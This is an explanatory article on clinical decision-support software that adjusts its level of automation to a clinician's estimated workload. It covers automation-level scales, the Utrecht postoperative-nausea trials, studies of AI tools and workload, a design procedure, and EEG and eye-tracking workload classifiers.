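# Clinical decision support that changes its level of automation with the clinician's workload

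## What workload-responsive decision support is

Workload-responsive decision support is medical software that estimates a clinician's current workload and adjusts what it does accordingly. It might hold back a message, send fewer alerts, switch from giving only a prediction to recommending a treatment, or carry out a step by itself. It combines clinical decision support, which many hospitals already run inside their electronic records, with adaptive automation, which engineers first developed for aircraft pilots in the 1970s.

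An anaesthetist is an hour into a long abdominal operation. The patient is stable, so the anaesthetist has time to think about what happens after the patient wakes. Many patients feel sick or vomit after surgery, and preventing it can take up to three drugs. The software has calculated this patient's risk and shows it on the screen, along with a suggestion to give two drugs. The anaesthetist rejects one because of the patient's heart rhythm and confirms the other.

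Suppose the same message arrives ten minutes later, when a vessel has torn, the blood pressure is dropping and the anaesthetist is calling for blood. A fixed tool still shows the message and waits for a click. An adaptive tool could delay the message until the bleeding is under control. Or it could do more of the job itself, either by preparing a standard order that needs one tap or by placing the order unless someone cancels it. Kappen, Noordegraaf and colleagues (2020) suggested both kinds of response for this decision in *Decision Support in the Context of a Complex Decision Situation*.

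One response makes the software quieter, while the other gives it more authority over the patient's treatment. Both are called "adaptive", so anyone approving an "adaptive" tool needs to find out which response it uses.

### Demand, workload and who does the switching

Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to give clinicians predictions, alerts or recommendations. In electronic health records, it also includes dashboards, order sets and documentation templates. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* lists these alongside pop-ups that require a response, which are one of the dominant kinds. The article cites a large academic health system where inpatient pop-ups fired 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of staff effort, and earlier research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of alerts.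 Much of the interest in better timing comes from findings like these.

Task demand is what the work requires, such as the number of patients and how ill they are. Workload is how much of a person's mental capacity the work takes up. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) describes workload as the result of both the task load and the person's capacity at that moment. A torn vessel places the same demand on a trainee and an experienced consultant, but the trainee may have no capacity left for a message about nausea. A tool that counts patients or alarms therefore measures demand and has to infer workload from it.

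Responding to workload also differs from reducing it. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics reported significantly lower workload with an AI tool than without it on the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task's workload. These ratings were used to measure the tool's effect, not to adjust its behavior. Many good tools lower workload this way, but a tool is workload-responsive only if an estimate of the workload changes what it does.

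In adaptable automation, the user changes the level of automation, for example by pressing a "mute for ten minutes" button. In adaptive automation, the system changes it, as when software mutes itself because the patient's blood pressure has crashed. The button keeps the clinician in charge, but it has two weaknesses. People misjudge their own performance and workload, as *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) points out, and pressing the button adds work when the user has the least time for it. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, describe this added work, and also note that a change the operator did not ask for can distract or disorient. They use "adaptive" for both arrangements and treat the user's command as one more trigger, so readers have to check which meaning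 a paper uses.

### Levels and stages

The best-known ranking of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. At the lowest level the computer offers no help. At higher levels it lists the options, narrows them down, suggests one, carries out that one if the person approves (level five), and carries it out unless the person stops it in time (level six). Above that the computer acts first and tells the person afterwards, with less and less obligation to do so. At the top, in the version reproduced in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015), it selects and executes the task and determines whether to tell anyone. For medicine the step from five to six matters most, because from level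 six the computer acts even if the clinician doesn't respond.

A single ladder hides something, though. A bedside monitor may collect every vital sign without help and have no say at all in the treatment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting a task into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation:

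- gathering information (recording the blood pressure)
- analysing it (calculating the risk of a cardiac arrest)
- deciding (choosing a drug and a dose)
- acting (changing the rate of the infusion pump)

An adaptive system can change its level of automation by taking over more or fewer of the stages. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes a non-medical example in which an operator processes vehicles. When workload is high, the software takes over only some of the information gathering. When the operator is overwhelmed and has begun to drop tasks, the software also analyses, decides and acts.

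A grid of ten levels and four stages is unwieldy for a hospital committee. Four levels are enough for most clinical software, and from here on, a level number without a qualifier refers to this scale.

| Level | What the software does | In the nausea example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows information on request | The anaesthetist opens a page that lists the patient's risk factors |
| 2 | Shows a prediction or an alert | A message gives the patient's risk of vomiting |
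| 3 | Recommends an action to confirm | The message names two drugs, and the anaesthetist accepts or declines |
| 4 | Acts unless the clinician stops it | The software places the order, and the anaesthetist can cancel it |

All four levels have counterparts elsewhere in medicine. At level 1, an assistant retrieves a patient's history or summarises recent laboratory results when a clinician asks. *BehaviorSFT* (2025) classifies such tasks as "partial automation" on its own scale for clinical AI agents, which runs from 0 to 5.

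Level 2 is in daily use at St. Luke's, a health network with 16 campuses, some near Philadelphia. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026), software there gives each patient a deterioration score between 0 and 100. If the score rises above 60, the software alerts a remote centre where a nurse watches all the patients on three screens. St. Luke's says the approach contributed to a 34% fall in cardiac arrests between 2022 and 2024, but this is the hospital's own before-and-after figure, and other changes may account for part of the fall. The threshold is an example of a fixed rule because, as described, it stays at 60 whether the nurse has one patient in trouble or ten.

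*A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* presents a level 3 system that suggests a repeat ECG, a change of medication or a transfer to intensive care, but leaves the decision to the staff.

Level 4 is rarer. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises Nahass and colleagues' evaluation of an alert system that automatically activated a hospital's rapid response team. Inpatient deaths were lower with the automatic notifications, and the team was deployed more often. This is a mild form of level 4 because the software summons the team, but the team still chooses the treatment. Software that adjusts a drug dose by itself within set limits, which *BehaviorSFT* gives as an example of "high automation", would go much further.

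### Where adaptive automation came from

Early designers set a fixed division of tasks between people and machines. They assigned each task to whichever did it better, using lists that go back to the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951. But in practice they often automated whatever the technology allowed and left the rest to the pilot, whose job was increasingly to monitor the automation.

People are poor at monitoring systems that nearly always work, though the laboratory evidence for this was still limited in 1992. That year, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues reviewed it in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, a report for the US Navy, which also described accidents in which monitoring failures in automated cockpits had played a major part. In one experiment, by Wickens and Kessel in 1981, some participants steered a moving target while watching for a sudden change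 in how the controls behaved, and others only watched. Those who only watched noticed the change significantly more slowly. In another, by Fuld, Liu and Wickens in 1987, participants sorted customers into queues. Those who only watched did better, but they were seeing a replay of their own earlier work, so the hard cases may have been familiar.

William Rouse, an American engineer, proposed adaptive automation in 1976, and a year later described a scheme that would divide tasks between the operator and the machine according to the operator's workload from moment to moment. Rouse later recalled that pilots who heard about it in those years responded with anything from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". The aim was to keep workload from going too high or too low. Although it is easy to forget in a busy hospital, the original idea included giving work back to people in quiet periods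 so that they stayed alert and kept their skills.

Researchers lacked a measure of workload that updated by the minute, so they turned to physiological signals. Hancock, Chignell and Loewenthal proposed in 1985 that these signals should guide the sharing of tasks. In *Psychophysiology and Adaptive Automation*, Byrne and Parasuraman (1996) gave them two roles. The signals can show how a given form of automation affects the person using it. As Abbass and colleagues explain, they can also be combined with models of the operator and measures of performance to regulate the automation.

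Meanwhile, the Navy paid for experiments. In 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet reliably shown, in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit, that the approach worked. Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013) reported in *Human-Automation Interaction Research* that adaptive automation had at least partly relieved three problems of fixed automation: uneven workload, complacency, and loss of situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next). Most of them had helped build the field, and they still considered the choice between system control and user control an open question.

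Working systems remained scarce outside the laboratory. The US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate let Apache helicopter pilots negotiate the division of tasks with the automation. In nuclear power, O'Hara and Higgins found few examples. One is General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, where operators choose between manual, semi-automated and automatic control of normal operations. If something abnormal happens, such as an emergency shutdown, the system switches to manual. This hand-back, the return of a task from automation to a person, comes when operators are likely to be busy with other tasks, which is the reverse of what most people expect from "adapts to workload". The designers may have had good reasons, since automation built for normal operations may be unreliable in an emergency.

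### The loop

Every workload-responsive system runs the same four steps over and over:

**estimate workload → apply the switching rule → change the output → observe the effect → estimate again**

In the operating theatre, the workload estimate might draw on the anaesthetist's heart rate, the number of alarms and the drugs given in the last few minutes. Systems that use bodily signals usually combine them using a classifier, a program trained on recordings of the same person, or of similar people, in known states.

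The switching rule determines how the system responds to the workload estimate. Each rule has thresholds, delays, and one or more triggers, which are the measurements or events that set off a change. A crude but complete rule would be "If estimated workload stays above 80 out of 100 for two minutes, hold all messages about nausea."

O'Hara and Higgins relay a list of four things the system can then change: who does a task, when it gets done, how the system interacts with the person, and what information it presents. Holding the nausea message changes when a task gets done, and placing the order automatically changes who does it.

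Designers can most easily neglect the step of observing the effect. The system has to detect whether the workload fell, and somebody has to check whether the patient still got the right drug. This step also makes the system's behavior hard to predict from its design alone, because each change alters the next estimate. Suppose the software takes over a task and workload drops below the threshold. The rule then hands the task back, workload climbs, and the software takes over again. O'Hara and Higgins warn of configurations that flip every few seconds for this sort of reason. Engineers know the problem from thermostats. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) reproduces a diagram of adaptive automation as a control system, in which one component estimates the mental demand of each task and another allocates tasks according to the operator's spare capacity.

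The newest overview, Vogl's *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (2026), divides the path from sensor to action into six layers: sensing, checking signal quality, modelling the individual's baseline and context, inferring the mental state, forecasting risk, and a policy for adapting. The first five come before any decision to change the automation because, Vogl argues, detecting a change in a person's state does not establish what the change means or whether automation should intervene. For example, an anaesthetist's pulse may rise because the patient is bleeding or because the anaesthetist has just run up the stairs.

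### Clinical use by late 2026

As of December 2026, searches of PubMed, preprints and recent news found no workload-responsive decision support in routine clinical use. They turned up proposals and simulated trials, including trials of a robotic suction tool for surgeons, but no product and no pilot on real patients. The searches did not cover device registers or vendors' websites, so they could have missed a feature that a company is already selling or testing.

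As late as July 2026, *Human-centered digital ecosystem* used the term "theoretical approach" for software that would rank, merge or filter low-value information before it reaches a clinician, and said it needed prospective testing. The paper warned that badly calibrated filtering could suppress something important or shift the work onto another professional group.

Parts of the loop exist separately. *A Clinical Decision Support System for Post-Surgical Cardiovascular Remote Monitoring* describes a heart-surgery monitoring system that caps alerts for each hospital unit and lets clinicians suppress repeats. This changes the output without any stated estimate of workload. Other software learns which alerts a prescriber tends to respond to and suppresses some of the rest. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that single-site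 studies found this feasible. Such software tracks habits more than workload, since a prescriber may dismiss an alert because it is useless, even on a quiet day.

TechTarget's *Using AI to balance nursing workloads in infusion centers* describes software at the University of California, San Francisco, that suggests which nurse should take which patient, for a charge nurse to accept or reject. The software evens out task demand among nurses without changing their decision support. It may well be the simpler purchase for a hospital that mainly wants its nurses to be less overloaded.

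Researchers have also made some progress on the first step of the loop alone. *Evaluating Cognitive Load in Clinical Workflows Highlights Leverage Points* derived measures of mental load from clinicians' logged activity in the health record and compared them with whether primary care patients started on a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. On one measure, based on repetitive actions, moderate effort was associated with more appropriate prescribing than very low or very high effort. On others, both unusually short and unusually intensive use of the record were associated with better prescribing. The article suggests that decision support could build on such measures, but a rule that simply increases help as load rises would fit these results badly.

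## Deciding whether the level should vary

An adaptive tool is worth building only if the best level of automation differs between quiet and busy hours. If a recommendation works better than a prediction alone in both, the hospital should install a tool that always gives the recommendation. Preventing nausea and vomiting after surgery is a good example because Kappen and colleagues could draw on tests of two levels of support before they proposed a flexible one.

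### Two levels of support for one decision

Guidelines tell anaesthetists to match the number of preventive drugs to the patient's risk, since giving every drug to everyone costs money and can cause side effects. The group in Utrecht calculated that risk from seven facts about the patient and the operation:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here s starts at 0.12 and falls by 0.017 for each year of age. It rises by 0.36 for a woman, 0.60 for a history of postoperative nausea or motion sickness, 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery, and 0.35 for an inhaled anaesthetic. It falls by 0.50 for a current smoker and by 1.16 for an outpatient.

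A 40-year-old woman who doesn't smoke, gets motion sickness and stays in hospital after abdominal surgery under an inhaled anaesthetic has an s of 1.23 and a risk of 77%. A 60-year-old male smoker who goes home the same day after knee surgery under intravenous anaesthesia has a risk of 7%. Most patients fall between these extremes, where the model is only moderately good. Given one patient who became sick and one who didn't, it assigns the higher risk to the one who became sick 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

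The University Medical Center Utrecht ran a trial with 79 anaesthetists and 12,032 patients between March 2006 and December 2007. It randomised anaesthetists rather than patients, because a doctor who sees the risk for some patients may start treating the others differently too. One group saw each patient's risk on the screen throughout the operation, with no advice about drugs (level 2). The other group worked as usual. The analysis left out anaesthetists with fewer than 50 patients in the trial, leaving 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients.

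Doctors who saw the prediction gave about twice as many preventive treatments as those who did not (rate ratio 2.0, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4) and directed them more towards high-risk patients. Yet 41% of their patients felt sick, vomited or needed a rescue drug within 24 hours, against 43% in the other group. The trial therefore found no benefit to patients (odds ratio 0.97, 0.87 to 1.10), although it was designed to detect a drop of ten percentage points.

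The group then moved up to level 3. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compared 1,483 surgical inpatients before and after the software began to recommend specific treatments as well as showing the risk. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients half a drug more on average, and the odds of nausea and vomiting fell (odds ratio 0.60, 0.43 to 0.83). The fall was larger in high-risk patients (odds ratio 0.45, 0.28 to 0.72). If 43% of patients would otherwise be sick, as in the earlier control group, an odds ratio of 0.60 would reduce that to about 31%.

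Recommendations may well work better than predictions, but nobody randomised patients or doctors between the two. Each study compared its tool with usual care, and the study of recommendations was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in the meantime could have contributed to its result.

Even with the recommendation on screen, anaesthetists did not follow it in 34% of patients. Kappen and colleagues suggest that they may have had good reasons, such as another illness or the patient's own wishes, or that they may have been unable to judge whether the advice suited the patient. A third possibility is that they were busy. If the refusals were sound, software that acts by itself would override good judgement in up to a third of patients. If anaesthetists couldn't judge the advice, the tool needs to give better reasons for it. Adapting the tool to workload would help much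 only if refusals cluster in busy periods, and we can't tell from the 34% figure whether they do.

So the nausea studies mostly support a better fixed tool. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* also proposed a fixed tool as the next step, one that would recommend drugs at lower levels of risk, and accepted that more patients would get them.

### Ambiguity and stakes

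The case for varying the level of automation comes from a more general argument about which decisions software should make. Kappen and colleagues sort decisions by their stakes (the harm a wrong choice can do) and their ambiguity.

A blood test with a known error rate gives uncertain information, which software can use in calculations. Information is ambiguous when nobody can put a sensible number on it, as when two radiologists read the same scan differently or a patient's symptoms fit no textbook pattern. An algorithm needs numbers, but experienced clinicians cope with ambiguity by recognising the situation as a whole, which takes little effort and lets them use details that aren't in any database.

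Their four combinations look like this when translated into the four-level scale:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | Automate as much as possible (level 4) | Software could make much of the decision while the clinician monitors it, but clinicians may lose situation awareness and skill, or reject the arrangement |
| **High ambiguity** | The clinician decides when there is time; in a highly demanding setting, software gives a standard recommendation (level 3) | The clinician decides, and software helps to gather information and reason about it (level 1 or 2) |

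Workload changes the recommended level of automation only when ambiguity is high and stakes are low. An anaesthetist with nothing else to do can weigh up the nausea drugs, but during a haemorrhage they will rightly ignore the question, and a standard answer is then better than none. Kappen and colleagues add that the level should ideally follow all three factors as they fluctuate. Their reasoning is much more persuasive for nausea than for deciding whether a bleeding child needs surgery, where busy clinicians have even more reason to make the decision themselves.

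Kappen and colleagues warn against choosing the level of automation directly from the table, because stakes and ambiguity indicate only what could go wrong if software takes over. Someone still has to decide whether those risks are acceptable.

For example, they ask how to weigh a day of vomiting against a fatal heart-rhythm disturbance caused by a preventive drug, even at odds of one in 100,000. Suppose 100,000 patients each receive one such drug. If a third of them would otherwise be sick, and the drug cuts that risk by a quarter (the effect that the Utrecht trial's planners assumed), about 8,300 people avoid being sick and one dies. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not settle whether the benefit justifies the death.

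Patients therefore have a say in the level itself. Kappen and colleagues argue that a move to fully automatic prevention may depend on whether patients accept its extra risks in exchange for less discomfort. In everyday use, the tool could also draw more attention to a patient who cares a great deal about avoiding nausea. The practical time to ask patients about their preferences is before the operation. At Utrecht, 98% of patients scheduled for elective surgery typically visited a preoperative clinic, where a nurse or doctor could record the answer without the pressure of an operation under way.

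### Holding advice or taking over

Kappen and colleagues suggest two flexible designs. One waits for a quiet moment, and the other raises the level of automation when workload gets too high. The designs depend on different assumptions. Kappen and colleagues presented both as ideas for the future and tested neither.

Holding the advice works only if the decision can wait. Under the Utrecht protocol, anaesthetists gave dexamethasone shortly after the patient went to sleep and the other two drugs about 30 minutes before the patient woke. Holding a message through the middle of a long operation may do no harm. But a message held from the start may miss the time for dexamethasone, and holding it until the patient is waking misses the planned time for all three drugs. Every held message therefore needs an expiry time, and the designer has to choose what the software does if the workload stays high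 until then.

Raising the level removes the problem of waiting but relies on the software being right without help. The 34% matters again here because at level 4 an anaesthetist who disagrees has to cancel the order. The tool would switch to that level when the anaesthetist is least likely to notice an unsuitable order.

For a first version, holding messages is the more cautious choice, since the typical failure is a missed or late dose of an anti-nausea drug. This reasoning would not apply if the held message concerned sepsis.

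### Whether more support lowers workload

Raising the level relieves a busy clinician only if more support means less work, which isn't obvious. Kappen and colleagues compare a risk score to a native speaker talking to someone who is still learning the language, because a sentence may be correct and still take effort to understand. In a separate article about barriers to using the nausea predictions, Kappen and colleagues suggested that adding a recommendation and the reasons behind the risk might reduce this effort.

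Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 professionals in seven countries. Thirteen of the studies concerned software that drafts clinical notes from a conversation, which generally lowered workload. Only three concerned decision support, and their results conflict:

- In a paediatric emergency department, workload on the NASA-TLX rose from 43 to 57 out of 100 after the introduction of an AI tool that predicts sepsis.
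- In simulated emergencies needing massive transfusion, staff rated their workload at 57.1 with a digital tool and 64.5 with paper.
- For a mobile tool that guides paediatric care, the review's table shows mental demand falling by almost half, while its discussion says that the tool did not lower mental workload.

Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. They suspect that checking the software's output adds work, but none of the 21 studies measured that with a validated instrument.

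If the sepsis result holds up, it is a reason to worry about increasing support as workload rises. Extra support in the form of alerts could raise workload further, which would trigger still more alerts.

AICare, the AI tool that lowered workload in nephrology and obstetrics, is a contrary case. It charts a patient's risk over time, lists the factors behind it and drafts a short recommendation. Sixteen clinicians each assessed five cases with the tool and five without, and their NASA-TLX workload scores averaged 41.55 with it and 47.49 without it (p = 0.023). *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* attributes the drop to the charts, which spared clinicians from piecing together a patient's history from tables of laboratory results.

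That mechanism is believable, but the six-point drop is smaller than the ten points that Gong and colleagues cite as the smallest meaningful difference. The clinicians didn't work faster with the system either. Among the 12 with usable recordings, a case took about 118 seconds with it and 113 without. Among the eight whose results allowed a comparison, accuracy was 72.5% with the system and 62.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. Confidence rose significantly, but that is an improvement only if the clinicians were right. They worked in a quiet office with a researcher beside them, so the study shows little about what happens when someone is already overloaded.

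Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, came closer to those conditions. They gave 35 clinicians from six US health systems 12 simulated cases based on real injured children. A voice described each case for about a minute and a half while a clock ran down, and the clinicians had to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no AI support. In others a display summarised the findings as they came in, and in the rest it also gave recommendations at the end, a quarter of which the researchers made deliberately wrong.

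| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Summary against no support | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Summary and recommendations against no support | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |
| Summary and recommendations against summary alone | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |

Mastrianni and colleagues found that the full package worked better than no support, but they did not establish that recommendations add anything to a good summary. Decision time did not change significantly, and they did not measure workload.

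The recommendations also often came too late. In 134 of the 408 decisions that were due to get one, the clinician answered before it appeared. These early answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for answers given with the summary alone, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. The recommendations may therefore not explain all of the better results. In an emergency, a tool that waits for complete information may give its recommendation after the clinician has already decided.

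All of the clinicians in this experiment worked under time pressure, and all of those in the AICare study worked without interruptions. To justify varying the level, a researcher would have to test the same levels of support under both low and high workload and find that the best level differs between them, which none of these studies did.

### Matching the help to the overload

"Workload" also doesn't specify what is overloaded. A person may have no visual attention to spare but plenty of capacity to listen, or may know what to do but lack a free hand. An experiment from outside medicine shows why this distinction matters for adaptation.

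Sixty university students operated a simulated military ground vehicle. They steered it along a route with a joystick, watched its video feed for armed enemies, and monitored a separate map on which icons appeared, moved or vanished. The two monitoring tasks competed for their visual attention, while steering was fairly easy. For 31 students, the help was a sound that played whenever the map changed, and for the other 29, it was a vehicle that could drive itself. Each student tried the help both switched on throughout and switched on and off as the map task became harder and easier.

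Students with the sound correctly identified 55% of the map changes, compared with 42% for those with the self-driving vehicle. This difference is partly unsurprising, because the sound announced map changes. The two groups did not differ significantly at spotting enemies.

When the help switched on and off with demand, heart-rate variability indicated lower workload in the students with the sound, but higher workload in those with the self-driving vehicle. Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats, and it tends to fall as workload rises. The researchers concluded that changing the level of a poorly matched aid had only distracted people.

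The questionnaire ratings did not follow the pattern in the heart data. Students with the sound reported more time pressure and effort than the others, perhaps because they became aware of how many changes they were missing. The experiment supports matching help to the overloaded resource, but it does not prove that a good match makes people feel less loaded.

The study also suggests that leaving help on can work better than turning it on and off, when the help places little burden on the user. Students caught 60% of map changes with the sound always on and 50% when it switched on and off. Across both kinds of help, though, they spotted slightly fewer enemies with constant help (71%) than with switching (75%). The researchers had built in a three-minute delay to imitate the time a system needs to detect overload, so in most busy spells the help arrived halfway through. A faster system might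 do better.

While the anaesthetist is dealing with a torn vessel, another panel on the monitor would compete with everything else they have to look at, and a spoken message would compete with the surgeon's voice and the alarms. Preparing the order so that it needs only one tap saves some handling, but the anaesthetist still has to think about nausea. A system that stays silent takes none of their attention. Designers should watch real cases to find out which of these helps most before anyone writes code.

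### A procedure for deciding

The steps below put the simpler rivals first, since any of them may make an adaptive tool unnecessary.

1. Find out whether the problem depends on workload. Take the records of the existing tool and compare how often clinicians miss or reject good advice in busy and quiet periods, using something crude such as the number of patients or recent alarms. Ask a sample of clinicians for their reasons. If busy periods look no worse, stop here and fix the advice.

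2. Build the best fixed tool. For nausea, that probably means a recommendation with a short reason, at a sensible alert threshold. It also means choosing a good moment, such as shortly before the two later drugs are due. A message tied to a stage of the operation may capture much of the benefit of waiting for a quiet moment, and it requires nobody to wear a sensor.

3. Remove alerts that rarely change care. This helps on quiet days as well as busy ones. It also avoids a perverse result in which the hospital buys one system to protect clinicians from another.

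4. Price the alternative of more staff. If a nurse has too many unstable patients, or an anaesthetist is managing a major haemorrhage alone, better-timed messages save seconds when the missing resource is another person. Include software that calls for help or evens out nurses' assignments in the same comparison.

5. If a problem remains, name what is overloaded. "The anaesthetist can't look away from the patient" is specific enough to design for. "High cognitive load" isn't. Drop any change of level that doesn't relieve the overload you have named.

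6. Set the highest permissible level for each decision before discussing triggers. Clinicians and patients should both take part, because they are deciding which errors are acceptable. High workload may be a reason to move up to that limit, but never to exceed it. The limit should also take account of automation bias, which can make a clinician's power to cancel worth less than it appears.

7. Decide between holding and taking over. Hold advice if it can safely wait, and give it an expiry time. Let the software act only if waiting would do more harm than an occasional wrong action, and if the clinician can realistically notice and reverse that action. If neither condition holds, keep the level fixed and get the clinician some help.

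8. Keep the fixed tool from step 2 as the competitor in every later test. Beating the old, badly timed pop-up is too easy. For nausea, an adaptive version has to do better than a well-timed recommendation that every anaesthetist gets, however busy the day.

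## Estimating a clinician's workload

A hospital that still wants an adaptive tool after those steps needs a running estimate of each clinician's workload. Because no instrument measures workload directly, software has to infer it from the clinician's physiology, the clinician's actions, or the demands of the work.

Most research on estimating workload focuses on body signals. Alsanousi and Prabhu (2026), in *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts*, reviewed 37 sources and found no signal that is both specific to mental load and ready for use in the field. Cheaper measures have limitations of their own.

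| Measure | What it detects | Data needed for one estimate | Burden on the clinician | What fools it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity (EEG) | Electrical activity linked to working memory and concentration | Ten seconds to about three minutes | High: a cap of electrodes, often with gel | Head movement, muscle activity, fatigue |
| Pupil size and gaze | Arousal and visual attention | 15 to 30 seconds | Moderate: special glasses or a camera | Changing light, the direction of gaze |
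| Heart rate and its variability | General arousal | 30 seconds to five minutes | Low: a chest strap | Exertion, stress, heat, breathing |
| Skin conductance | Sweating, a sign of general arousal | About 30 seconds | Low: a wristband | Emotion, movement, temperature |
| Record-system logs and mouse movement | How someone is using the computer | Seconds for the mouse, usually a shift or more for logs | None | Work away from the computer |
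| Recent events and actions | What has just happened and how the person responded | Three to five seconds | None once the model exists | Practice, a change in the task |
| Patient numbers, severity, staffing, alarms | Task demand | Seconds to a whole shift, depending on the data feed | None | Differences in capacity between clinicians |

### Questionnaires as labels

To build an estimator, a developer needs examples labeled with the right answer. A common source of these labels is the NASA-TLX, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance after a task. The developer pairs the score with the signals recorded during the task, and a program learns which signals go with high scores.

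The same questionnaire can't guide a live system because its score arrives after the task and covers all of it. A high score for a four-hour operation doesn't show which ten minutes were the hardest. Asking more often doesn't solve the problem. Boehm, Matzke and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, mention a driving study that collected a single rating every eight seconds, but they expect such frequent questions to interfere with the task. An anaesthetist dealing with a torn vessel would reasonably ignore the questions.

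Ratings are also imperfect labels. Boehm and colleagues point out that a mental shortcut may feel easier than a careful calculation but give a worse answer. Said, Gozdzik and colleagues (2020) noted in *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* that few studies had checked the questionnaire's validity in health care.

One alternative is to measure spare capacity. In the detection response task, a small buzzer vibrates every three to five seconds and the person presses a switch as soon as they feel it. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task is using up their attention. Boehm and colleagues cite a driving comparison in which ratings separated the workload conditions best, the buzzer test came fairly close, and a brain signal did much worse.

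The easiest way to label workload is by the difficulty of the task. A researcher makes one version hard and another easy, then assumes that everyone doing the hard version has a high workload. Of the 25 experiments that Alsanousi and Prabhu examined, 21 varied the difficulty, 18 collected ratings and 16 measured performance, and many combined these methods. Two estimators described as detecting "high workload" may therefore have been trained to detect different things, so a buyer should ask what the labels were before asking about accuracy.

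### Body signals

The evidence is strongest for EEG. Brain waves of about four to eight cycles a second, particularly over the front of the head, grow stronger as people hold more in working memory. A meta-analysis cited by Alsanousi and Prabhu estimated the effect of load on these waves at 0.68 standard deviations. Another meta-analysis found that pupils were 0.72 standard deviations wider during hard educational tasks than during easy ones.

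Those are respectable averages, but individual readings overlap heavily. If readings in the easy and hard conditions followed bell curves of equal width, with means 0.7 standard deviations apart, the best single cut-off would sort only about 64% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers therefore combine many features and collect data over longer periods.

Signals from a chest strap or wristband are much easier to collect but harder to interpret. In a driving simulation with 892 people, average heart rate distinguished the workload conditions better than heart-rate variability did. In a short assembly task, heart-rate variability did not correlate with rated workload or performance among the 27 people with usable recordings. Skin conductance did not reliably distinguish levels of workload in a complex, changing task.

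In an operating theatre, things other than workload would affect all of these signals. The anaesthetist's pupils change when they look from a dim monitor to a brightly lit wound. Bending to adjust a line disturbs the EEG and may raise the pulse, and talking to the surgeon alters breathing.

Adding a sensor improves a workload estimate only if its errors have different causes from those of the sensors already in use. Heart rate and skin conductance both respond to exertion and emotion, so combining them does little to rule out a false reading. Alsanousi and Prabhu recommend pairing signals that have different weaknesses, such as heart rate with pupil size where the lighting is steady. They also warn against assuming that a model will be as accurate in the field as in the laboratory. One aerospace model in their review predicted the difficulty of flight tasks almost perfectly, but much of this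 research uses simulators and a few dozen people, often students.

Brain activity may fall at very high workload, perhaps because the person is exhausted or has stopped trying to keep up. An estimator that equates more activity with more load could then show a falling workload when the clinician is overwhelmed.

### The Purdue classifier

Researchers at Purdue University built one of the few estimators meant to control an assistant during surgery. Barragan, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, tested it on people operating a surgical robot from a console. Its job was to label each stretch of recording as high or low workload:

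1. A cap with 32 electrodes records the EEG 250 times a second. In the second version, a pair of glasses also records gaze and pupil size 60 times a second.
2. Software cuts the EEG into pieces of five seconds and the eye data into pieces of 15 seconds, the shortest that gave usable measures of where the eyes came to rest.
3. For each piece of EEG, it calculates how much of the signal's energy falls into each of four frequency bands. Four bands from 32 electrodes give 128 numbers.
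4. For each piece of eye data, it calculates five numbers: average pupil size, how many times the gaze settled, how long it stayed each time, how far it travelled, and how clustered the resting points were.
5. A neural network combines the pieces over a longer window, between 10 and 170 seconds, and gives its verdict.

The EEG-only version used data from eight people who moved small objects between pegs on four separate days. The robot's controls worked normally in half the trials and were inverted in the other half, so that moving a hand right sent the instrument left. The network was trained on some sessions and tested on others. Its accuracy rose from 68% with ten seconds of data to 78% with 100 seconds. The best result, with 170 seconds, was also 78%.

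For the version with eye tracking, ten students passed a needle through a simulated body cavity, which filled with blood in half the trials. The researchers averaged the EEG across all electrodes, reducing it to four numbers, and added five from the eye tracker. Accuracy peaked at 80.25% with 125 seconds of data. The system was already usable with 25 seconds, since extending the window to 75 seconds added only two percentage points and going further added less than one.

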